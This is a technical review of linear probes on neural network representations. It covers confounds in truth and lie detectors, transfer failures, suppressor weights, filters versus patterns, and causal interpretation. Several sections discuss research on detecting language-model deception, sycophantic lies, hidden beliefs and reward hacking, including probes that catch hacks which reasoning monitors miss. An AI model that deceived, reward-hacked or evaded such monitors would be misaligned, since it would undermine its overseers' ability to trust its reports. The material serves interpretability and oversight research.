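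|---|---|---|
| True, long | (1, 3) | +20 |
| False, short | (−1, −3) | −20 |
| True, short | (1, −3) | −16 |
| False, long | (−1, 3) | +16 |

The probe correctly classifies every statement of the kinds it trained on and misclassifies the other two kinds. If a test set contains only short truths and long falsehoods, the AUROC is 0. An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore suggests that the probe uses a feature that is negatively correlated with the label in the new data. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty would fail in the same way, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training representations, which all lie on the line through (1, 3).

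The encoder already represented truth well before any change to the training set. Adding equal numbers of short truths and long falsehoods to that set moves the class means to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The direction becomes (2, 0), so length no longer affects the score.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 texts. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Because the probes read the last token's vector, they could use this difference to tell the texts apart. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation.

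### Truth probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's vectors, and the classifiers worked on topics outside the training set. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b and then negated the test statements. Accuracy on scientific facts, a topic missing from training, was 81–83% depending on the layer, but it fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing, when the facts were negated. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

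Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data. Their candidates included "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". The second is much harder to rule out, because researchers need training statements they can label with confidence, and most such statements are commonly believed.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the failure on negations. They approximated a statement's representation as

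h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the mean for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The vector t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P reverses under negation.

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements has the direction 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, going from false to true moves the representation by 2(t_G − t_P), so the probe's score changes by the dot product of these two vectors, 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²). If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't separate negated truths from negated falsehoods. If t_P is longer, it scores the falsehoods higher.

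Bürger and colleagues therefore trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. On unseen topics, logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy and a difference-of-means probe 92.2%. The extra training probably helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little because their 550 negations made up only about 3% of the training examples.

A harder test used role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer. Logistic regression and difference-of-means had nearly tied on new topics. On 49 clear lies and 55 honest replies from these scenarios, logistic regression fell to 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across training samples, while difference-of-means reached 90.5%. The best result, 93.8%, came from a method that first finds t_G and a direction for negation, then fits a logistic regression to the scores along those two directions.

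### Threshold, direction or label

When accuracy falls on new data, the threshold is the easiest thing to check. Suppose true statements score +4 and false ones −4 in training, and a new format adds 6 to every score. The probe now gives 10 and 2, labels everything true and is right half the time, yet its AUROC is still 1. A few labelled examples in the new format are enough to move the threshold. Bürger and colleagues saw a mild version of this when affirmative and negated statements needed slightly different thresholds along the same direction.

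If the AUROC falls too, moving the cut-off will not help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for each type transferred well to the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

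A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't rule out a general truth direction. They are right, but the joint probe was tested only on held-out examples of the kinds it had trained on. As they point out, it could also succeed by adding up narrow directions. If truth moves factual statements along (1, 0) and sycophantic ones along (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 1) can separate true from false in both, even though the two kinds share no truth direction.

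They also found an excellent predictor of transfer. For probe directions w_A and w_B, and test data with covariance matrix Σ, it is

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data predicted AUROC across pairs of datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between their directions. Two directions can have a low cosine and still rank texts almost identically if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the texts barely vary. The close fit is partly expected, because if one probe separates the test data well, another whose scores correlate strongly with it will usually do so too.

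Labels can also change meaning between datasets. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they labeled true statements as lies because these violate the user's expectation. Probes trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing the labels would raise this to about 0.72, so the probes partly track factual truth. Before collecting more data, a researcher would have to decide whether she wants to detect falsehoods or violated expectations.

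### From falsehood to deception

The label a probe is trained on and the name it is given differ more for deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some open-source models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, which even a perfect truth probe would miss. Definitions of lying also vary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count any statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief, even when the model is role-playing a flat-earther.

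Von Klinski and colleagues retrained a range of earlier linear probes, including three from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work on detecting strategic deception. The first was a logistic regression trained on true scientific statements, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. It learned to tell the two cases apart from the vectors of the statement's tokens. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes such instruction pairs as the standard training data for deception probes. The second probe used role-play scenarios with an incentive to tell the truth or to deceive. The third subtracted the vector for "No" from the vector for "Yes" after the question "Are you being deceptive?"

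The new test data came from 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In the second, the true and the false answer both followed the persona prompt. A third test set truth against obedience: the question was "What is 7+6?", the instruction required square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

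| Training contrast | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Square brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with incentives | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True or false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True or false statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

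The first probe depended on the difference in prompts, since it fell below chance once the prompts matched. On the brackets test, a deception probe that scored 0.170 ranked obedient answers as more honest. Even if the wrong sum that the researchers inserted doesn't count as deception, a probe with nothing to detect should score about 0.5. Among the earlier probes, only the "Are you being deceptive?" one beat chance on this test, with 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 on the first test, so its direction seems to be reversed.

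The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training set includes questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and it labels each of the two possible answers by whether it is factually correct. This is the same remedy as adding short truths and long falsehoods in the earlier example. The perfect score on brackets is therefore unsurprising, and the 0.976 on unfamiliar personas is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests in the study, including the one with brackets, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

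That probe comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, both activation probes got much worse. A language model that judged the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

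Many directions can fit the same labels, which helps explain why probes with similar training accuracy diverge so much on new data. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it from the representations and looked for another. They found 20 such directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. We can't tell from the training labels alone which of these will work on another kind of deception.

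### What successful transfer rules out

A probe's success on a new dataset rules out a confound only if the confound is no longer correlated with the label in that dataset. In the example with statement length, a probe that detects only length would still score perfectly on another topic if the true statements were still the long ones.

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) tested how well probes for five ethical frameworks transfer from one framework to another. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on duty-based ethics was 67% accurate on scenarios about virtue, while one trained on commonsense morality was 51% accurate on justice. They had planned to treat uneven transfer as evidence that the probes did not rely on surface cues. But when they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions on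 the new wording correlated only weakly with those on the original. All the scenarios came from one benchmark, so some of the transfer may also have come from shared wording.

The probes' confidence also stayed high when they failed. A logistic regression's probability depends only on the input's position along w, so it doesn't reflect how far the input lies from the training data in other directions.

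*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a more ambitious transfer, from code to internet text. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, for instance by exploiting a bug in the tests. Goodfire found a difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet texts that scored highest along it. One was about computers built to be fast only during speed tests, and another about a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task.

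Those texts make it unlikely that the direction only tracks the style of the synthetic code. They don't show whether it distinguishes cheating from writing about cheating. This matters for a monitor because an honest model may discuss how a test could be gamed. Goodfire also reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss.

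The false-alarm rate on honest attempts is especially important here. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks, so a probe that flagged every attempt would be right just as often. The label "reward hacking" is also broad. Goodfire's description includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions, and a probe could detect the first two well but miss the third.

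### Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret these features, so a probe built on them might be less likely to rely on patterns specific to the training set. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

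They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% and the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50%. For scarce and imbalanced data, they used validation data to choose the best method, and adding SAE probes to the five ordinary methods under consideration did not improve the test result on average. Validation data are unreliable when labels are flipped, so there they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the original representation, and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

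Logistic regression also did better under distribution shift, on eight datasets with changes such as translating the prompts. On a task of detecting the phrase "living room", one SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. An interpretable feature can therefore respond to fewer inputs than its description suggests. Removing features that looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the lost performance, so spurious features were not the main problem.

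SAE features did help with one set of bad labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the feature must have done worse than logistic regression on the other sentences.

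SAEs still trail logistic regression when the labels match the features exactly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests both on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Logistic regression had a mean F1 score of 0.974 (1 is perfect), while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. This weakens the argument that SAEs score lower only because human labels don't match the features a language model really uses. The regression was trained on plentiful labelled data, so the comparison does not cover scarce labels.

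## What do a probe's individual weights mean?

A large weight on a coordinate does not show that the coordinate has anything to do with the property. Suppose the property adds a signal s to one activation, while unrelated noise n enters two of them:

h₁ = s + n

h₂ = n

The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), because h₁ − h₂ = s. The weights are equally large, but h₂ contains no information about the property. The probe uses h₂ only to subtract the noise from h₁, which makes h₂ a suppressor variable.

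A zero weight can mislead too. If h₁ = s + n and h₂ = s, the best weights are (0, 1). The probe gives h₁ no weight, although a change in the property s changes both coordinates by the same amount.

The case with weights (1, −1) comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), a paper about brain recordings. Neuroscientists often train linear classifiers on signals from many electrodes and then read the weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who trusted such a map might cut the wrong tissue. The same algebra applies to a linear probe on the coordinates of a representation.

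Their remedy is to distinguish the filter from the pattern. The filter is the weight vector that best extracts a property from the representation. The pattern is the direction in which the representation changes, on average, when the property changes. When h₂ = n, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). When h₂ = s, they are (0, 1) and (1, 1).

### An uninformative coordinate with twice the weight

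Haufe and colleagues also give an example with numbers. Two classes have normal distributions with means μ₊ = (1.5, 0) and μ₋ = (−1.5, 0) and the same covariance matrix:

Σ = [[1.02, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]

The diagonal entries are each coordinate's variance within a class, and −0.30 is the covariance between the coordinates. h₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot distinguish them by itself.

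The log-odds of the positive class come from the ratio of the two densities. Each density is proportional to exp(−½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)). When we take the logarithm of the ratio, the quadratic term hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancels because both classes share Σ, which leaves

log-odds = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The best weights are therefore w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Linear discriminant analysis computes them from this formula, and an unpenalised logistic regression approaches them as the data grow. Here the determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

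Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [[0.15, 0.30], [0.30, 1.02]]

Multiplying by μ₊ − μ₋ = (3, 0) gives w = (7.1, 14.3), which is proportional to (1, 2). The second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first, even though it carries no information about the class on its own.

| Score | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | Correlation with label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 93.1% |
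| h₂ | 0 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 50% |
| h₁ + 2h₂ | 3 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 99.0% |

The correlations are from the paper, and the other columns follow from the means and Σ. The 0.04 is due to finite sampling, since the true correlation is zero when the class means are equal. Within a class, h₂ tends to be low when noise pushes h₁ up, so adding 2h₂ cancels some of that noise. The gap between the classes stays at 3 while the spread falls by a third. Including h₂ makes the probe harder to interpret but reduces its error rate from 6.9% to 1.0%.

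### From the filter to the pattern

To find the pattern, ask how much each coordinate changes, on average, when the score rises by 1. Let s = w·h be the score, with h and s both centred on zero, and write

h = a s + ε

where ε is whatever part of the representation is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with s removes ε and leaves Cov(h, s) = a Var(s). Since s = w·h, the left side is also Cov(h)w. Therefore

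a = Cov(h)w / Var(s)

Haufe and colleagues prove that every filter has exactly one such pattern. A researcher with several probes whose scores are correlated regresses h on all the scores together.

Cov(h) is the covariance over both classes combined. In the example, the distance between the class means adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of h₁, so Cov(h) = [[3.27, −0.30], [−0.30, 0.15]]. For w = (1, 2), Cov(h)w is (2.67, 0) and Var(s) is 2.67, so a = (1, 0). A higher score goes with a higher h₁ and, on average, no change in h₂.

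Substituting w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) into the formula gives a vector proportional to μ₊ − μ₋. This probe's pattern is therefore the difference-of-means direction, which a researcher can compute without fitting a probe. Haufe and colleagues point out that, for these classifiers, the pattern contains nothing beyond what one learns by comparing each coordinate with the label separately. The equivalence is not exact if the probe has a penalty or the classes are not normal with equal covariance.

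The formula also returns a pattern for any weight vector, including a useless one. The probe w = (0, 1) performs at chance in the example, but its pattern is (−2, 1), with the entry of larger magnitude on h₁. This pattern correctly describes how h varies with the probe's score but is unrelated to the classes. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking a probe's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

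Brain recordings can test the distinction between patterns and filters because physics predicts how the signal from a small electrical source inside the head spreads over the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythmic components from a resting person's recording, then looked for the single source that best explained each component's pattern and the single source that best explained its filter. The sources' predicted effects correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98 and with the filters at 0.27 to 0.56.

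That is good evidence for patterns in a system where signals add up linearly before reaching the electrodes. Inside a neural network, a property may move the representation along a curve, as with the days of the week arranged in a circle, or in different directions for different inputs. The pattern is then an average that may not describe any particular change.

### When logistic regression and difference of means agree

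In the example, the filter (1, 2) and the difference-of-means direction (1, 0) are 63 degrees apart, though both are correctly computed from the same data. The difference of means points along the displacement between the classes, while the filter deviates from that direction to reduce the effect of noise.

The two directions agree when μ₊ − μ₋ is an eigenvector of Σ, so that Σ⁻¹ does not rotate it. This means that noise along the line between the means must be uncorrelated with noise in every perpendicular direction. Then no suppressor is available, and the filter stays aligned with μ₊ − μ₋. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) says that the two coincide only if the variance is the same in all directions, which is stricter than necessary. If we set the covariance of −0.30 to zero in the example, both directions become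 (1, 0), even though the variances are still 1.02 and 0.15.

A strong L2 penalty also brings them together, as the formula for logistic regression weights showed earlier. With least squares, the penalised weights are proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. In the example this works out as (0.15 + λ, 0.30):

| λ | Weights, scaled so the first is 1 | Accuracy |
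|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 99.0% |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 97.7% |
| 0.45 | (1, 0.5) | 95.8% |
| 1.35 | (1, 0.2) | 94.2% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 93.1% |

At the bottom of the table, the weights equal the pattern, and the probe no longer cancels noise. Applying the filter-to-pattern formula there makes the estimate of the pattern slightly worse, because Cov(h) times (1, 0) is proportional to (1, −0.09). The score now contains noise that is correlated with h₂, and the formula includes that correlation in its result. A researcher who already has a difference-of-means direction should not apply the formula to it.

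### Why weights change while accuracy barely moves

From the first row of the table to the second, the weight on h₂ relative to h₁ halves, with a loss of 1.3 percentage points. Nearly duplicate coordinates make the problem far worse. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. A probe with weights (1, 1) and one with weights (3, −1) give scores that also correlate at 0.99. Someone reading the weights would say that the second coordinate counts for the property in one probe and against it in the other, but the two probes would classify almost every input the same way.

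Such probes fit the data almost equally well, so small differences in the sample determine which one training produces. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.99 this factor is about 50, so the standard errors are seven times as large. The errors in the two weights mostly go in opposite directions, so they change the score by a multiple of h₁ − h₂, which has a standard deviation of only 0.14. A probe retrained on a fresh sample can therefore have quite different weights and almost the same accuracy.

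Penalties settle the choice, but for reasons of their own. An L2 penalty again selects the shorter vector, (1, 1). An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, tends to keep one of two near-duplicates and set the other to zero. Which one survives can change with the sample. A researcher who sees 20 nonzero weights out of 768 might conclude that the network stores the property in 20 coordinates, when many others carry it just as strongly. (The set of surviving coordinates also depends on the choice of axes.)

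Sparse weights do not imply a sparse pattern, nor does a sparse pattern imply sparse weights. In the two cases at the start of this discussion, the filter (1, −1) has the pattern (1, 0), and the filter (0, 1) has the pattern (1, 1). An L1 penalty strong enough to remove h₂ from the filter (1, −1) would put the noise back into the score.

Haufe and colleagues tested all this in a simulation with 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples, fitted logistic regressions to each, and measured how well the weights correlated with the true signal pattern:

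| Logistic regression | Weights | Pattern computed from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 | 0.96–0.99 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.96–0.99 |
| L2 penalty | 0.76 | 0.96–0.99 |

The penalties helped, but much less than converting the weights to a pattern. Each channel's covariance with the label did as well as the patterns, consistent with the shortcut above. Correlation with the label did less well, at 0.87, because the distractor raised the variance in the upper left corner, which lowered the correlation there even though the signal was as strong as in the lower left.

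A channel with very large activations can have a high covariance with the label even when their correlation is weak, so it makes sense to look at both covariance and correlation.

The weights varied much more between datasets than the patterns did. Some of that variation came from changes in the best filter rather than sampling error, because each dataset also had a new noise covariance. But the negative weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal, appeared consistently and would have passed a significance test. Resampling therefore detects only part of the problem. Averaging the weights of 100 retrained probes removes sampling error but keeps these suppressors, because the best possible probe also uses them.

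### Attribution methods inherit the problem

A suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. If h₂ in the first example were 0.1n instead of n, the probe would need a weight of −10 on h₂ to cancel the same noise, ten times in magnitude its weight on the coordinate with the signal.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023, first posted in 2021) describes how a doctor could misread a model. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who sees that sex affects the prediction may wrongly infer that sex affects the risk of disease.

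They turned the 64-channel simulation into a benchmark for attribution methods. They trained logistic regressions on 8 × 8 images with the signal on the left and the distractor in both upper corners, applied each method to the trained models, and measured how well the importance scores separated pixels with signal from pixels without it.

Even with a strong signal and a nearly perfect classifier, two popular methods, LIME and permutation importance, had a median AUROC of only about 0.6. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single input, while permutation importance shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the model gets. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network in shares, did moderately well. The linear pattern came close to a perfect score. Some methods rated the corner with only the distractor above the corner with only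 the signal.

Wilming and colleagues used the conditional version of SHAP, and it still credited suppressors. The worked example with weights (1, 2) shows why. If the calculation reveals h₂ first, the expected score doesn't change, so h₂ gets no credit. If it reveals h₁ first, h₂ then gets credit for correcting the noise in h₁, so h₂'s average credit over the two orders is generally not zero.

How much this benchmark counts against the methods that failed it depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. For linear data, the pattern estimates that association, so it was almost certain to score best. Permutation importance measures how much the model depends on a feature, and by that standard it is correct to credit a suppressor. A hospital, for example, would want to know that its model stops working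 when the patient's sex is missing from the record.

Nonlinear models need a different calculation because they have no single weight vector to convert. Haufe and colleagues point to an older measure that works in principle for any model. It takes the average score among all inputs that share a given value of a feature, and defines the feature's importance as how much that average varies across values. In the worked example, the average score is the same for every value of h₂, so h₂ has zero importance. These averages are hard to compute for realistic models and data.

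In 2025, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen proposed PatternLocal as a more practical option. It fits a linear approximation to the nonlinear model near a single input, then converts its weights into a pattern. They reported that it produced fewer false attributions than existing methods on nonlinear problems with known answers. The conversion has the same limits as in the linear case, and it also depends on how well the local approximation fits.

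### How large are suppressor weights in practice?

Uninformative coordinates can get large weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) studied how often this happens by adding artificial signals to real recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. This meant they knew which electrodes carried the signal, while the noise stayed realistic. They found that some settings produced no false positives, and that electrodes without signal were unlikely to get a high weight in most cases.

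This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Suppose only h₁ carries the signal, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the two coordinates within a class and ρ their correlation. The formula for w gives

w₂/w₁ = −ρσ₁/σ₂

With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.1, the suppressor's weight is a tenth of the other weight. To make it twice the other weight, Haufe and colleagues used a correlation of −0.77 and a second coordinate with less than half the standard deviation of the first. They say they chose the numbers to produce a particular weight vector.

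The weight on h₂ is larger than the weight on h₁ partly because of the coordinates' units. Over the whole dataset, the term 1 × h₁ has a standard deviation of 1.81 and the term 2 × h₂ has one of 0.77, so the informative coordinate still moves the score more. Comparing wᵢσᵢ instead of wᵢ is an easy precaution that removes the effect of scale, but it does not remove the suppressor.

Applying the reassuring result to language models would be risky. Electrodes that are far apart may share little noise, but every coordinate of a residual stream receives contributions from the same attention heads and MLP blocks. A probe on 768 coordinates can also cancel noise using hundreds of small weights, none of which would stand out as a false positive. Until someone measures the noise correlations in a given representation, it is safest to assume that any weight could be either detecting the signal or cancelling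 noise.

### Which direction describes a concept in a network?

Fel and colleagues applied the distinction between filters and patterns to neural networks. They wanted to train models not to rely on an unwanted concept, such as the background of a photograph, so they had to decide which direction represents that concept.

They argue for the pattern by considering a later read-out that computes r·h. If changing the concept moves the representation h along the pattern v, the read-out is insensitive to the concept only if r·v = 0. Requiring r·w = 0 for the probe's weights w does not ensure this. In the worked example, r = (2, −1) is orthogonal to the filter w = (1, 2), but moving one unit along the pattern v = (1, 0) still changes the read-out by 2.

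They also show that the two directions are points on one scale. For a unit vector u, let R² be the squared correlation between u·h and the label, and let V be the variance of u·h. A least-squares probe maximises R². The difference of means maximises R² × V, so it favours directions along which the representation varies a lot. These are the values for the worked example:

| Direction | R² | V | R² × V |
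|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (1, 2) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.69 | 3.27 | 2.25 |

The filter predicts the class better, but the representation varies much less along its direction. More generally, continuum regression chooses the direction that maximises R² × V^γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the least-squares probe and γ = 1 the difference of means. As γ grows further, the labels matter less and the direction approaches the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance.

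Fel and colleagues compared directions along this scale on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds against land or water. In their training set of 2,066 birds, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They trained classifiers on frozen representations from the image model DINOv2 and penalized reliance on the estimated background direction. They then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy.

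With the least-squares direction, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell once the direction turned towards the principal component. A logistic regression direction did better than the least-squares one. Fel and colleagues suggest that at low γ the penalty fell on low-variance directions, so the classifier could still use the background along higher-variance ones.

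The experiment covers one dataset and one image model, and it does not test what happens when a researcher intervenes along each direction in a trained network. It is also no reason to avoid using a probe as a detector, where a high R² is the goal. But the result agrees with the algebra, and it is a good reason not to assume that a probe's weight vector shows where a concept lies.

The same distinction applies to sparse autoencoders. The encoder computes how active a feature is, so its weights act as a filter. The decoder writes the feature back into the representation, so its weights act as a pattern. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend the encoder's weights for detecting a concept and the decoder's for specifying its direction.

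### Predicting the representation from its features

A pattern picks up everything correlated with the label, a weakness that a filter can avoid. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, one coordinate encodes truth and another encodes length, but the two properties are only partly correlated. The first coordinate, h₁, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus noise with variance 0.1. The second, h₂, is +3 for long statements and −3 for short ones. Three quarters of the true statements are long, and three quarters of the false ones are short.

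The class means are (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5), so the difference of means is (2, 3). A probe with these weights sorts statements mainly by length and gets 75% right. Logistic regression approaches the weights (20, 0.37), nearly ignores length, and classifies over 99% correctly. Here the filter (the logistic regression weights) is a better guide to where truth is encoded. The pattern (the difference of means) is still a correct summary of the averages, since true statements are longer on average in these data.

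The remedy is to regress h on truth and length together, which gives the pattern (1, 0) for truth and (0, 3) for length. Each pattern describes how the representation changes with one property while the other stays fixed. This works only if the researcher has thought of length and the two properties are not perfectly correlated.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use the term "encoding probe" for a regression that predicts the representation from a set of known features. To measure a feature's contribution, they remove it, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained share of the representation's variance rises. This puts the contributions of all features on one scale, unlike probe accuracies for tasks with different numbers of classes.

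They tested the method on BERT and on three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model: the original, one fine-tuned to transcribe speech and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. On the original model, ordinary linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The encoding probe gave the opposite ranking, with unexplained variance rising more when the phonetic features were removed than when the speaker's identity was.

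These results are compatible because accuracy depends on how cleanly a property separates from the noise, while the encoding probe measures how much of the representation varies with that property. R² and V differ in much the same way. The difference is clearest in the version fine-tuned on speakers. In its last few layers, removing the speaker's identity left almost all the variance unexplained, and removing the phonetic features made hardly any difference, but an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers with better than baseline accuracy.

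Shen and colleagues also asked whether probes for syntax only detect which word is present, since many words almost always have the same part of speech. They gave the encoding probe both syntactic features and word vectors. Removing the word vectors increased the unexplained variance more, but removing the syntactic features also increased it, in both BERT and the speech models.

They take this as evidence that the models encode syntax beyond what the words alone explain. That seems likely, but they used word vectors that don't change with context. The label "noun" or "verb" for "love" therefore also gives the regression information about which meaning is intended, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax may come from meaning.

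The rankings also depend on how much detail the researcher uses to describe each feature. In one check, replacing the probabilities of all speech sounds with a single best guess made the phonetic features explain less of the representation. A feature can therefore look unimportant because its description is crude. A later layer can also use a feature that accounts for very little of the variance.

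## Which causal conclusions can be drawn from a probe without an intervention?

A researcher who can decode sentiment from a language model's representation may want to conclude that the sentiment of a text changes part of the representation, or that this part changes what the model writes. Either causal claim can be true without the other. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues added a property to a random half of a network's inputs and found that probes could decode it. Because the property was assigned at random, it must have changed the representation, but the result does not show that the network used it.

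Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, distinguish studies of how the brain represents stimuli from studies of how it generates cognition, and argue that the usual models are poorly suited to studying how it generates cognition.

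### The rules for one model at a time

The label describes something that came before the measured activity in a stimulus-based experiment, such as the sound a person heard, and something that came after it in a response-based experiment, such as the hand the person moved.

An encoding model, like Shen and colleagues' encoding probe, predicts the activity from the label, and a decoding model predicts the label from the activity. "Encoding" here refers to the direction of the prediction, not to a network's encoder. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that an ordinary probe is a decoding model. Comparing the mean activity of two classes is a simple form of encoding model.

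A coordinate is relevant in encoding if it varies with the label when considered by itself. It is relevant in decoding if even the best possible classifier does worse without it, given all the other coordinates. These are the conclusions that follow:

| Label | Model | Coordinate is relevant | Coordinate is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Encoding | The stimulus affects it | The stimulus does not affect it |
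| Stimulus | Decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Response | Encoding | Inconclusive | It does not affect the response |
| Response | Decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Only an encoding model of a stimulus shows clearly whether or not the stimulus affects a coordinate. If the coordinate varies with the stimulus, then one affects the other or something else affects both. When the researcher chooses each stimulus by flipping a coin, only the coin affects the stimulus, so the stimulus must affect the coordinate.

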